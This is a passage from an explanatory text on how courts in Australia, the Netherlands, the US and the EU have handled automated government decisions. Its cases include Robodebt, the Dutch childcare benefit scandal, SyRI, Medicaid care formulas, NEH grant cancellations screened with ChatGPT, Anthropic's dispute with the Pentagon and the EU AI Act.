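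A successful claimant no longer owed her debt, but the decision did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so later claimants could not read them. The second tier usually published its decisions, but claimants who had won at the first tier had no reason to appeal. That left only the department to appeal, and it did not.

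It was unusual for the department not to appeal. Carney told the commission that it "rapidly appealed" when a decision threatened a major policy. In the Robodebt cases, it accepted the minor losses and kept averaging income. Bill Shorten, who was minister for government services when the commission reported, told Parliament that the department had neither appealed against the decisions nor followed them, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

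Some officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read the key 2017 decision. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) puts the volume at 13,000 decisions a year, which partly explains how an important one could go unnoticed. It also reports that the scheme took 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. There were 431 decisions against averaging, about one for every 900 of those people, so even if the department had lost every case, it could have kept nearly all the money.

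In September 2017 Carney learned by email that the government would not renew his appointment. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Carney was now free to criticise the scheme in public, and he did so in a 2018 journal article. The article worried officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, and they asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, and the scheme continued for another fifteen months.

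### A concession a week before the hearing

Deanna Amato, a 33-year-old local government employee, first learned that she supposedly owed 2,754 dollars when the government took her whole tax refund of 1,709 dollars. The department had been writing to an old address. It had calculated the debt by averaging her income and had added a penalty because she did not reply. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, took her case to the Federal Court.

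In September 2019, with the hearing approaching, the department cancelled her debt. This could have ended the dispute without a ruling, but her lawyers continued. According to InnovationAus, the government conceded the case a week before the hearing. It accepted that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. The court made orders to that effect on 27 November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first decision.

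Both sides had agreed on the orders, so the judge did not have to write a full judgment about averaging. The orders covered one woman's debt, but the government had conceded that its standard method was unlawful and could hardly defend it against anyone else. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, predicted that the government would probably have to pay the money back. That month the government announced that it would no longer base debts on averaging alone, and in 2020 it decided to cancel every debt calculated wholly or partly by averaging.

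Six other people had brought a class action, a single claim on behalf of everyone in the same position. It represented about 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, to compensate some of them for lost interest. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement on 11 June 2021 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2021). In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed much more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

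A single claimant achieved what 431 tribunal decisions had not. Her case was in open court, where a ruling on the method would have set a precedent, and her lawyers were willing to go on after the department had given her what she was owed. Without their help, she would have had little reason to continue.

### What Australia changed afterwards

Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. She was dismayed that officials had behaved dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In the preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she also named four bodies that had failed to hinder the scheme: the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's lawyers.

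The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The most important for software is that the government should consider one legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people would have a clear way to challenge a decision, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts would be able to see the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body that can audit automated systems for fairness and bias. The Australian *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle.

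Parliament first replaced the tribunal, partly because the previous government had filled it with political associates. The Administrative Review Tribunal took over in October 2024. It must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. It also has a panel for important questions, and other members must take the panel's guidance decisions into account.

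These rules would have made Carney's decisions public in 2017, when journalists and legal aid lawyers were already looking for arguments against the scheme. But a department that loses can still apply the decision only to the person in that case and carry on as before. Recommendations that its lawyers identify significant decisions and report them to senior officials would keep those officials informed, but would not stop them from knowingly ignoring a decision.

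Australia does not appear to have passed the general law on automated decisions by early December 2026. From 10 December 2026, a privacy act passed in late 2024 requires federal agencies and many businesses to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people. This is much less than the commission wanted, because people cannot learn from a privacy policy how the software calculated their debts.

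Individual cases are still uncovering problems. In 2024 the tax office took 4,660 dollars from Charmaine McNair's refund to repay family benefits. The benefits agency told her that it could not review the deduction because the tax commissioner had made it, and the new tribunal dismissed her application. She also sued the commissioner. *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* (Partis, 2025) reports that her case prompted a review of "systemic issues" in these automated deductions.

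In 2025 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia considered when a casual worker has "earned" a wage under the benefit rules. They held that it depends on the contract, but is usually at the end of each hour, day or shift. The timing affects which fortnight the wage counts in, the detail that averaging had ignored.

### Is a computer-generated letter a decision?

In 2018, while Robodebt was still running, Australian judges disagreed about what counts as a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.1 million dollars, including some 300,000 dollars in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter that seemed to offer this if he paid about 839,000 dollars by 30 January 2015. Nobody had signed it, but a senior official's name was printed at the bottom. He paid. The tax office then told him the letter had been a mistake and he still owed interest.

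An officer had entered details into a computer template, which produced the letter. Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, and that the office could not reverse it. On 25 May 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two votes to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had considered whether to cancel the interest.

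The majority's rule protects the public from paying for every faulty template. But the recipient of a letter cannot see whether anyone thought about it before it was sent, and an authority could use the same rule to disown any letter it regrets. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that the law should adapt as authorities automate their work, and that letting an official disown what looked like a decision would undermine good administration. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018. *'It is a bad look'*, an article on the case, takes its title from a senior tax official's description of the refusal to cancel the interest.

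The ruling also raises a problem for people who want to challenge software, because courts often review only "decisions". If a computer sends out a refusal that no official has thought about, there may be nothing to review. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) analyses the case with this problem in mind. Parliament can prevent it by statute. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head, so people with Robodebts did not have to argue about whether a decision had been made. The French family-benefits fund relies on a similar argument when it denies that its risk scores are decisions.

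### Repaying everything for a small mistake

Dutch parents could appeal the tax office's decisions to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Raad van State, or Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. The division publishes its rulings, whereas secrecy kept Carney's decisions from other claimants. Lower courts generally follow the division's rulings. Between 2008 and 2020 it ruled in 1,591 cases about childcare benefit, about a thousand of which concerned decisions that the parents had not been entitled to any benefit.

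The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare for working parents, who pay the rest themselves. From 2005 the tax office paid it in advance with few checks. After 2009 it checked more systematically, and parents who could not prove they had paid all their costs for a year had to repay the whole year's benefit. Because the office looked back over several years at once, some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

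Two parents received 15,937 euros in benefit in 2014 and could not account for 2,174 euros, about 14 per cent of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed the full amount. In a case from January 2018, a parent who could not account for 190 euros had to repay thousands.

The statute did not specify what should happen when parents could prove only part of their costs. The tax office chose a strict interpretation, and the judges accepted it from 2011. They abandoned it in two rulings on 23 October 2019, which required the office to weigh the size of the mistake against the consequences. Parliament had not changed the relevant words, so it is hard to argue that the law had left the judges no choice before.

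### Why the judges kept to the strict rule

A parliamentary inquiry condemned the court in December 2020, along with ministers and the tax office. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, the same day the court's president, van Ettekoven (2021), published a reply in a law journal. He called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the legal reasoning of the highest administrative court. Ten months later, the judges concluded in the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) that the criticism was justified, and they apologised.

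The first cases gave the judges a misleading picture. In one, the parents could account for only 1,600 of the 60,000 euros they had received. Some childminding agencies had applied for benefits in parents' names and taken the money, and some district judges thought that many parents had knowingly taken part. Demanding full repayment seemed right when a family could prove nothing. But the court made this its general reading of the statute after seeing few of these disputes, so parents who had made small mistakes also had to repay everything.

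Politicians also favoured strictness. The Raad van State also advises on bills, and its advisers had warned that a benefit system this large needed a hardship clause, which would let officials make exceptions. The government ignored the advice, and Parliament rejected amendments with the same aim. After a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, most members of Parliament wanted the tax office to be stricter. In 2014 they voted down a request to investigate how harshly the office was recovering childcare benefit.

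The Rotterdam district court did not follow the strict rule. Its judges asked parents to repay an amount in proportion to what was missing, and wrote to the Raad van State to explain why. Judges from both courts discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Raad van State did not change its position, answer the letter or address Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings. Bolhuis (2021) notes in *Mens of computer* that only a small minority of judges, mostly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict rule.

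More than sixty judges took part in the childcare cases at the Raad van State. Some had doubts, and the judges debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Several later recalled that colleagues stressed the need for consistent rulings so strongly that it was hard to object to unfair results. The judges now describe their early reading of the statute as a trap they had fallen into.

The Dutch administrative judges also relied on what the tax office told them. Its representatives regularly said at hearings that parents could pay 24 affordable monthly instalments, after which the office would not collect the rest. In practice, the office ignored some of a family's other debts when calculating what the family could afford, and it pursued some parents for money they did not have. Disputes about collection went to different courts, so the administrative judges rarely saw what happened after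 they ruled.

As the mistakes in the files became smaller, the judges relaxed the rule in limited ways. In June 2016 they stopped the office from reclaiming benefits more than five years old, and from demanding everything back over rounding differences. From 2015 they also encouraged settlements, and the two sides settled about a hundred cases. Each settlement helped one family, but nobody at the court kept a record of the settlements or told the district judges about them, and the district judges went on applying the strict rule. The judges now think that settling the worst cases kept them from changing the rule.

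On 8 March 2017, the day Carney decided his first Robodebt case, the Raad van State ruled that the tax office had acted unlawfully when it abruptly stopped paying benefits to parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Two days later the office's senior legal specialist on benefits drafted a very critical memo about how it had treated them, but managers did nothing with it. Staff had already concluded in 2013, according to Anderson (2022), that reclaiming a whole year's benefit for the smallest shortfall was disproportionate, but a plan to change this had petered out.

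Parents withdrew 21.2 per cent of their district court appeals before the hearing, according to Schuurmans (2021), a law professor who found the figure alarming. Some may have withdrawn because the tax office conceded, but others may have given up.

The judges had made a general rule too early and then applied it about a thousand times, so they now recommend deciding case by case and leaving room for exceptions when a court does not yet know the full range of disputes under a new law. Parents could ask the tax office to reconsider old cases after October 2019, and Parliament added a hardship clause and a duty of proportionality to the statute.

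### The risk model that nobody brought to court

From 2013 the tax office also used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check. The model gave each application a risk score, and for years it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. The highest administrative court had handled hundreds of repayment cases while the model was running, but nobody had asked the court to rule on the model.

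The law gave the judges little reason to examine how a parent's file had been selected. When a parent appealed against an order to repay money, the court had to decide whether she could prove that she had paid for childcare. It made no difference whether an official had picked her file because of a score, a tip-off or chance. The rulings dealt with childminding contracts, proof of payment and time limits, because the parents' legal position depended on them.

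Parents also did not know that there was a score. The tax office compiled the papers for each court case, and parents and lawyers complained that it left some out. Even a judge who had seen one parent's score could not have learned from it that the model picked out foreigners more often. Finding that out would have required comparing thousands of files, including those of families the office had left alone, who never went to court.

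The two faults made each other worse because the model sent more foreign parents for checks, and the strict rule turned any small mistake officials found into a ruinous debt. If the judges had required proportionate repayment in 2012, the model would still have discriminated, but most families with minor errors would have owed hundreds of euros instead of tens of thousands.

### Nitrogen software that opponents could not check

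In the same years, the same court was much more demanding about other software. From July 2015 the Dutch government ran a programme to reduce the nitrogen that settles on protected nature areas from farms, traffic and industry. The government predicted that the total would fall, and let developers build new cattle sheds and roads that would add back part of the predicted reduction. Applicants calculated their project's effect with a program called AERIUS, and authorities relied on the result when granting permits.

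Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms. The permits allowed pollution now in return for reductions later, so the groups wanted to know how fast the government had assumed nitrogen levels would fall. In its ruling of 17 May 2017, the Raad van State (2017) recognised that the software used in such decisions could be a black box for people who want to contest them, leaving those people in a weaker position than the authority. It held that ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without waiting for a request.

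The judges did not need to find a mistake in AERIUS. RIVM, the public health institute that had taken over managing the program, had concluded that it worked correctly. The duty exists so that opponents and judges can check such a conclusion for themselves. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had written a great deal about the rest of the ruling but overlooked this part.

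In August 2018 the Hoge Raad, the highest court for tax disputes, still applied the rule to the software that municipalities use to value homes for tax. The nitrogen programme itself ended in May 2019, when the Raad van State, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, held that the government could not grant permits based on reductions it had not yet achieved.

In their 2021 study the judges admitted that they had been scrutinising government decisions more closely since about 2015, including on nitrogen, but had not done so with the strict childcare rule. Much of the difference probably came from who brought the cases. The environmental groups had experts, knew about the program and challenged it directly. The parents came one at a time, sometimes without a lawyer, and the judges treated each case as a matter of missing receipts.

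### SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A law that took effect in 2014 let authorities link up to seventeen categories of personal data, such as work, debt and housing records, and compare them with a risk model. Officials then received reports on people flagged for a closer look. Four local authorities had used it, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

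Civil liberties organisations and the trade union federation FNV sued the state in 2018, asking a civil court to strike down the legislation rather than waiting for a flagged resident to appeal. The Hague District Court ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020 in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020).

The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but held that the law did not fairly balance this aim against the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI was a simple set of rules or a system that learned from data, and the judges could not tell who was right. They also could not check whether the state had dealt with the danger that a system aimed at poor areas would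 discriminate against their residents.

Like the Italian teachers, the claimants won without having to prove that the system made mistakes. The residents benefited too, including those who had never heard of SyRI. The ruling came about two years after the claim and six years after the law took effect.

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended because the court had made the legislation itself unenforceable. In Australia, the department's failure to appeal had kept Robodebt going, because each tribunal decision cancelled only one debt. The lack of an appeal in the SyRI case also meant that no higher court confirmed the reasoning, and judges elsewhere in the Netherlands do not have to follow a district court. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* nevertheless predicted that the ruling would have influence far beyond the country.

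In 2024 the Dutch Parliament passed a law that lets authorities, and in some cases private organisations, pool personal data in partnerships against crime and fraud. Its opponents call it "Super SyRI". The judges in The Hague had objected to SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards, not to the linking of files as such, so they had not ruled out a law of this kind.

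## American courts on benefit algorithms, grants screened with ChatGPT, and military use of AI

The Dutch judges who ended SyRI objected that nobody outside the government could check its risk model. American courts had already dealt with similar secrecy in disputes over formulas that set how much home help disabled people received. In 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on cancelled grants that officials had screened with ChatGPT. The claimants had obtained the exact question an official typed.

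### Home care by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, under federal supervision. It can pay for care at home so that disabled people do not have to live in institutions. Idaho used a formula to set a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability. In 2012 a group of them sued, complaining that the state had cut their budgets by as much as 42 per cent without explanation, Courthouse News reported. The state called the formula a trade secret until the lawsuit forced it to disclose the details, according to *ACLU seeks statewide due process protections*, a statement by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the claimants.

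The federal court in Idaho relied on due process, the constitutional rule that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's benefits. In 2014 it allowed a class action and blocked the cuts, which restored an estimated $16 million of assistance. It also refused to approve the state's proposed letters. The court later explained that the letters did not include the reason a budget had fallen, so the recipient could not effectively challenge the cut. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 2015.

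A 2016 settlement required Idaho to develop a new system with the participants' help. The state then considered an assessment tool whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the user's manual, and asked the court for permission to withhold it. Judge Candy Dale refused in 2023, writing that withholding the manual even during an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023). The following year the court appointed a special master, an outsider who works with both sides, to speed up progress. The claimants' lawyers say in ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* that Idaho has still not introduced a fair system.

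Twenty other states and the District of Columbia use the same tool, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). Judge Dale's order applied only to Idaho, and there is no clear public sign that any of the others changed its practice in response. Recipients elsewhere may have to sue to read the manual.

Arkansas lost on different grounds, because it had not properly told the public about an algorithm before adopting it. Until 2016 nurses decided how many hours of help a disabled person needed. The state then gave the job to the algorithm, which claimants alleged cut their hours by 43 per cent on average. Seven of them sued on 26 January 2017 (dates from Arkansas Department of Human Services, *Court Ordered Information*). A judge issued a temporary order twelve days later, but it protected only the people who had sued. In May 2018 Judge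 Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule lawfully. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people depended on the programme.

The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment because the federal Medicaid regulator told it that professional discretion was too subjective and that the regulator had approved no alternative to the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. So the state brought the algorithm back through an emergency rule. Griffen blocked that rule too and held the department in contempt, but in 2019 the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because his earlier order had not expressly forbidden an emergency rule (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)).

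Meanwhile the department put the rule through public comment. The claimants' lawyer says in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* that the formula gave most recipients about five hours of care a day, compared with about eight before 2016. Legislators approved it at that stage anyway, though one assured the protesters it was not the system he wanted. The claimants had won the right to be consulted about a formula, but had not regained the hours they had lost.

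### One question to ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds research, archives, museum exhibitions and books. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees learned by email that their grants, worth more than 100 million dollars in total, were over. According to the federal judge who heard the case (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties, chose which grants to end. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had previously worked in government or managed grants.

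Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The NEH's staff had therefore rated every grant awarded under President Biden for its connection to DEI. Fox looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He pasted short project descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain the answer, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

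ChatGPT answered yes for a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion". It also answered yes for a museum pavilion to house a whale skeleton, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of the laws of ancient Rome. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. Fox copied the explanations word for word into his lists of grants to cancel.

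Congress had put the NEH's chairman in charge of its grants. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects that the spreadsheet itself showed to be unrelated to DEI, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version told grantees that their work no longer matched the agency's needs and priorities, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

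### How the question became public

Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, followed on 12 May with a group of grantees. Judge Colleen McMahon heard the cases together in Manhattan. Later that year, without knowing about the use of ChatGPT, she issued a preliminary injunction that kept the agency from spending the money on anything else.

American judges normally review an agency's decision on the administrative record, everything the officials considered, directly or indirectly. The government produced a record of 27 documents, which did not show who had picked the grants or how, and none mentioned AI. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and let the claimants look for the rest. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. McMahon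 found that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete.

American claimants can get much further than those in the French benefit-score case if a judge lets them question the officials who used the software. The grantees asked for judgment soon after they had this evidence, on 6 March 2026 (American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026)), and won on 7 May, thirteen months after the cancellations.

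The associations were also lucky that Fox had saved ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet. The officials had sent other messages on Signal, which they had set to auto-delete. The associations wanted McMahon to penalise the government for this, but she declined because they had won without the messages. An official who read the chatbot's answers on a screen and typed a list of names would leave much less evidence.

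### Did it matter that a chatbot did the screening?

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. DOGE had no legal power over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the NEH's chairman and a presidential order could not transfer it. The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A new administration may choose different projects to fund, within the limits of the statute, but may not withdraw grants from private scholars because it dislikes the views it sees in their work or associates them with the previous president.

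The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination. ChatGPT's answers were important evidence because hundreds of them showed that it had flagged a project for concerning a particular race, sex or other protected group. Fox defended these results under oath. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which Black Americans were killed during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". He had also searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay".

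The government argued that any bias came from ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes", and compared the argument to a lawyer blaming a chatbot for invented cases in a brief. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

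Other courts do not have to follow McMahon, a district judge, but her reasoning would apply to almost any software. It is also more useful to claimants than the majority's view in the Australian case Pintarich that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had thought about it. Under McMahon's reasoning, officials are responsible for the output even if they do not think about it.

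The grantees would have won even if DOGE had not used ChatGPT. DOGE had marked 1,057 of the grants as DEI, and it cancelled several hundred others because they dated from the Biden administration. McMahon ruled for both groups. Her finding that DOGE lacked the power to cancel grants did not depend on how carefully Fox read the applications.

ChatGPT also let two people who knew nothing about the humanities sort through more than a thousand projects in three weeks, and it wrote down a reason for each one. Officials who discriminate rarely explain themselves this fully, so claimants usually have to infer the motive from a pattern.

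McMahon thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated questions what answer Fox wanted. She cited no expert evidence for this, and ChatGPT's "no" for the West Texas veterans grant suggests that it at most tended to give that answer. The wording of the question seems a better explanation for the "yes" answers, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or history.

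### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

The Authors Guild and its fellow claimants had also argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious". The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside any decision that is. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *State Farm* ruling of 1983. The government had dropped a requirement that new cars protect passengers automatically, with airbags or self-fastening seat belts, because it had concluded that the belts would do little good. It had not considered keeping the requirement for airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data, give a satisfactory explanation, and not ignore an important aspect of the problem.

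Here too, judges may not replace the agency's policy with their own. But they review the agency's reasoning as well as the result, so their test is harder to pass than Lord Diplock's test of rationality. The agency must also give its real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. Since *Chenery*, an agency has had to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time.

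McMahon did not apply the test to ChatGPT. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some challenges to cancelled grants under this Act belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which decides whether the government owes money but generally cannot order officials to change a decision. The Authors Guild's side accepted that the orders seemed to block this claim in her court. She did not have to decide the question because the constitutional claims led to the same remedy. Her findings still make it fairly easy to see what the test would require.

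The first problem is that Fox gave ChatGPT only a short description, although the NEH held full applications and expert reviews. The second is that a grantee cannot learn what standard DOGE applied from a reply such as "Yes", followed by a few words about inclusion. Fox could not supply the standard himself because he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI. Asking the chatbot afterwards would not help, since its answer would be new text written after the decision.

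DOGE also ignored matters that Congress considered important. The statute directs the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, which is close to the opposite of Fox's criterion. Fox's question also didn't address what would happen to grantees who had made plans that depended on the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had taken leave from teaching because her grant required it.

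The two veterans' projects raise a further objection, because an agency that treats similar cases differently has to explain the difference. A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so the difference might come from chance. An agency could check for this by running each question several times. McMahon's account of the screening includes no such check.

Agencies could still use chatbots. Suppose the NEH had written a criterion based on its statute, given the model whole applications, kept the questions and answers, and had someone who knew the field read the results before deciding. A judge might well uphold that decision even if the model made some mistakes, because the reasons would come from an official who could defend them. But officials could learn to produce the paperwork without doing the reading. To detect that, a court would need the kind of evidence McMahon obtained, such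 as how often the reader had disagreed with the model.

Courts can also apply the test to sweeping decisions made without software. In March 2026 the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, found that the government's 2025 pause in grant funding was arbitrary and capricious, according to the law firm Feldesman (2026).

### What the grantees got back

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices, to tell every affected grantee about the ruling and not to cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. Because she had certified a class action, the order covered people who had never sued. The first order in the Arkansas case, in 2017, covered only the claimants named in the lawsuit.

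The order did not require the government to pay anyone immediately. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) has taken a step to comply by posting a notice on its website about reinstating grants, but the notice does not show how many people have been paid. Some of the loss is permanent. Valerie Orlando, a professor at the University of Maryland, was due a research stipend for the summer of 2025, and Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because the NEH was funding it.

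The associations had also challenged the closure of NEH programmes and the loss of staff. McMahon dismissed that part early in the case, and the associations appealed (American Council of Learned Societies, *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding*, 2026). In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar dispute about research grants at the University of California (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*). Such a refusal sets no precedent, so the Court has yet to settle where grantees should bring these claims.

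### The Pentagon and Claude

Companies that supply AI can try to limit how the government uses it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the systems that depend on them. It did so under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

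In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

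The courts ruled within months, far faster than the Strasbourg court did for James Malone. A large company knows at once that the government has blacklisted it, and can afford to sue in two places. But the judges were deciding whether the government had punished speech and whether it could treat a supplier as a risk, not whether the armed forces may use AI to select targets or watch Americans.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have bound the Pentagon to its proposed limits. The government could still buy from another company that asks for none. The September ruling may encourage it to do so, because a supplier that keeps enough control over its model to enforce a limit gives the Pentagon a reason to call that supplier a risk.

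The people the military might watch or target have the strongest interest in those limits. American federal courts require a claimant to show a concrete injury of their own. The humanities scholars could point to a cancelled payment, but someone whose messages an AI system had searched would probably never find out.

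## Rules written in advance: the EU AI Act and Canada's directive

Someone who never learns that government software has searched her messages cannot challenge the search in court. A rule written in advance can still protect her, because it binds the authority from a fixed date whether or not anyone complains. The European Union has written such rules into a statute, the AI Act. Canada has a directive that ministers issued to their own departments, and the United States has memoranda from the White House budget office.

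Rules written in advance can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for public authorities will apply from December 2027. The French cases about cameras in Moirans and Nice began and reached judgment well within that period.

### ChatGPT arrives during the drafting

The Commission planned to regulate AI according to what people use it for. It wanted to ban a few uses, leave most others alone, and attach strict duties to a list of "high-risk" uses, such as policing, hiring and deciding on public benefits. The method came from European product safety law, in which a manufacturer checks that a lift or a toy is safe for its intended purpose before selling it.

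The same large language model can write birthday cards and screen benefit claims, and the 2021 proposal had no obvious place for a system without a single purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the bill. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI that December. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for the companies that develop such models. France, Germany and Italy argued that November that codes of conduct would be enough, and negotiators settled the question a month later.

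The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every developer must document its models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

EU legislators agreed on the AI Act thirteen months after ChatGPT appeared, which is quick for a legislature, but they were lucky that the bill was still open. Had ChatGPT appeared a year after adoption, the EU would have needed an amendment. The legislators partly prepared for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and add uses to the high-risk list by itself, unless the Parliament or the member states object. French judges gave the head of state a similar power over motor cars in 1919, but set few limits on it.

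The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the member states did so in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains.

### What the Act requires of public authorities

The bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims of certain crimes, prevent a specific and serious threat, or locate people suspected of listed serious crimes. Police can use an exception only if national law allows it and a judge or an independent authority has approved the use. The Metropolitan Police scan millions of faces in London under a policy they wrote themselves, but a force in Paris or Madrid could not lawfully do so under its own policy alone.

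The EU AI Act requires a public authority to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. *Article 27*, on the European Commission's website, extends this duty to private bodies that provide public services and exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. The authority must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who will supervise the system, and what happens if the harm occurs. It must keep the assessment up to date, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, and send the result to a regulator.

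The authority also has to register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Most of the database is open to the public, but police and migration authorities register in a closed section and supply less information. If the supplier has not registered a high-risk system, the authority may not use it.

The people who supervise the software must have the training and the power to overrule it. When a system identifies people from a distance, two supervisors must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a member state may exempt its police from this rule.

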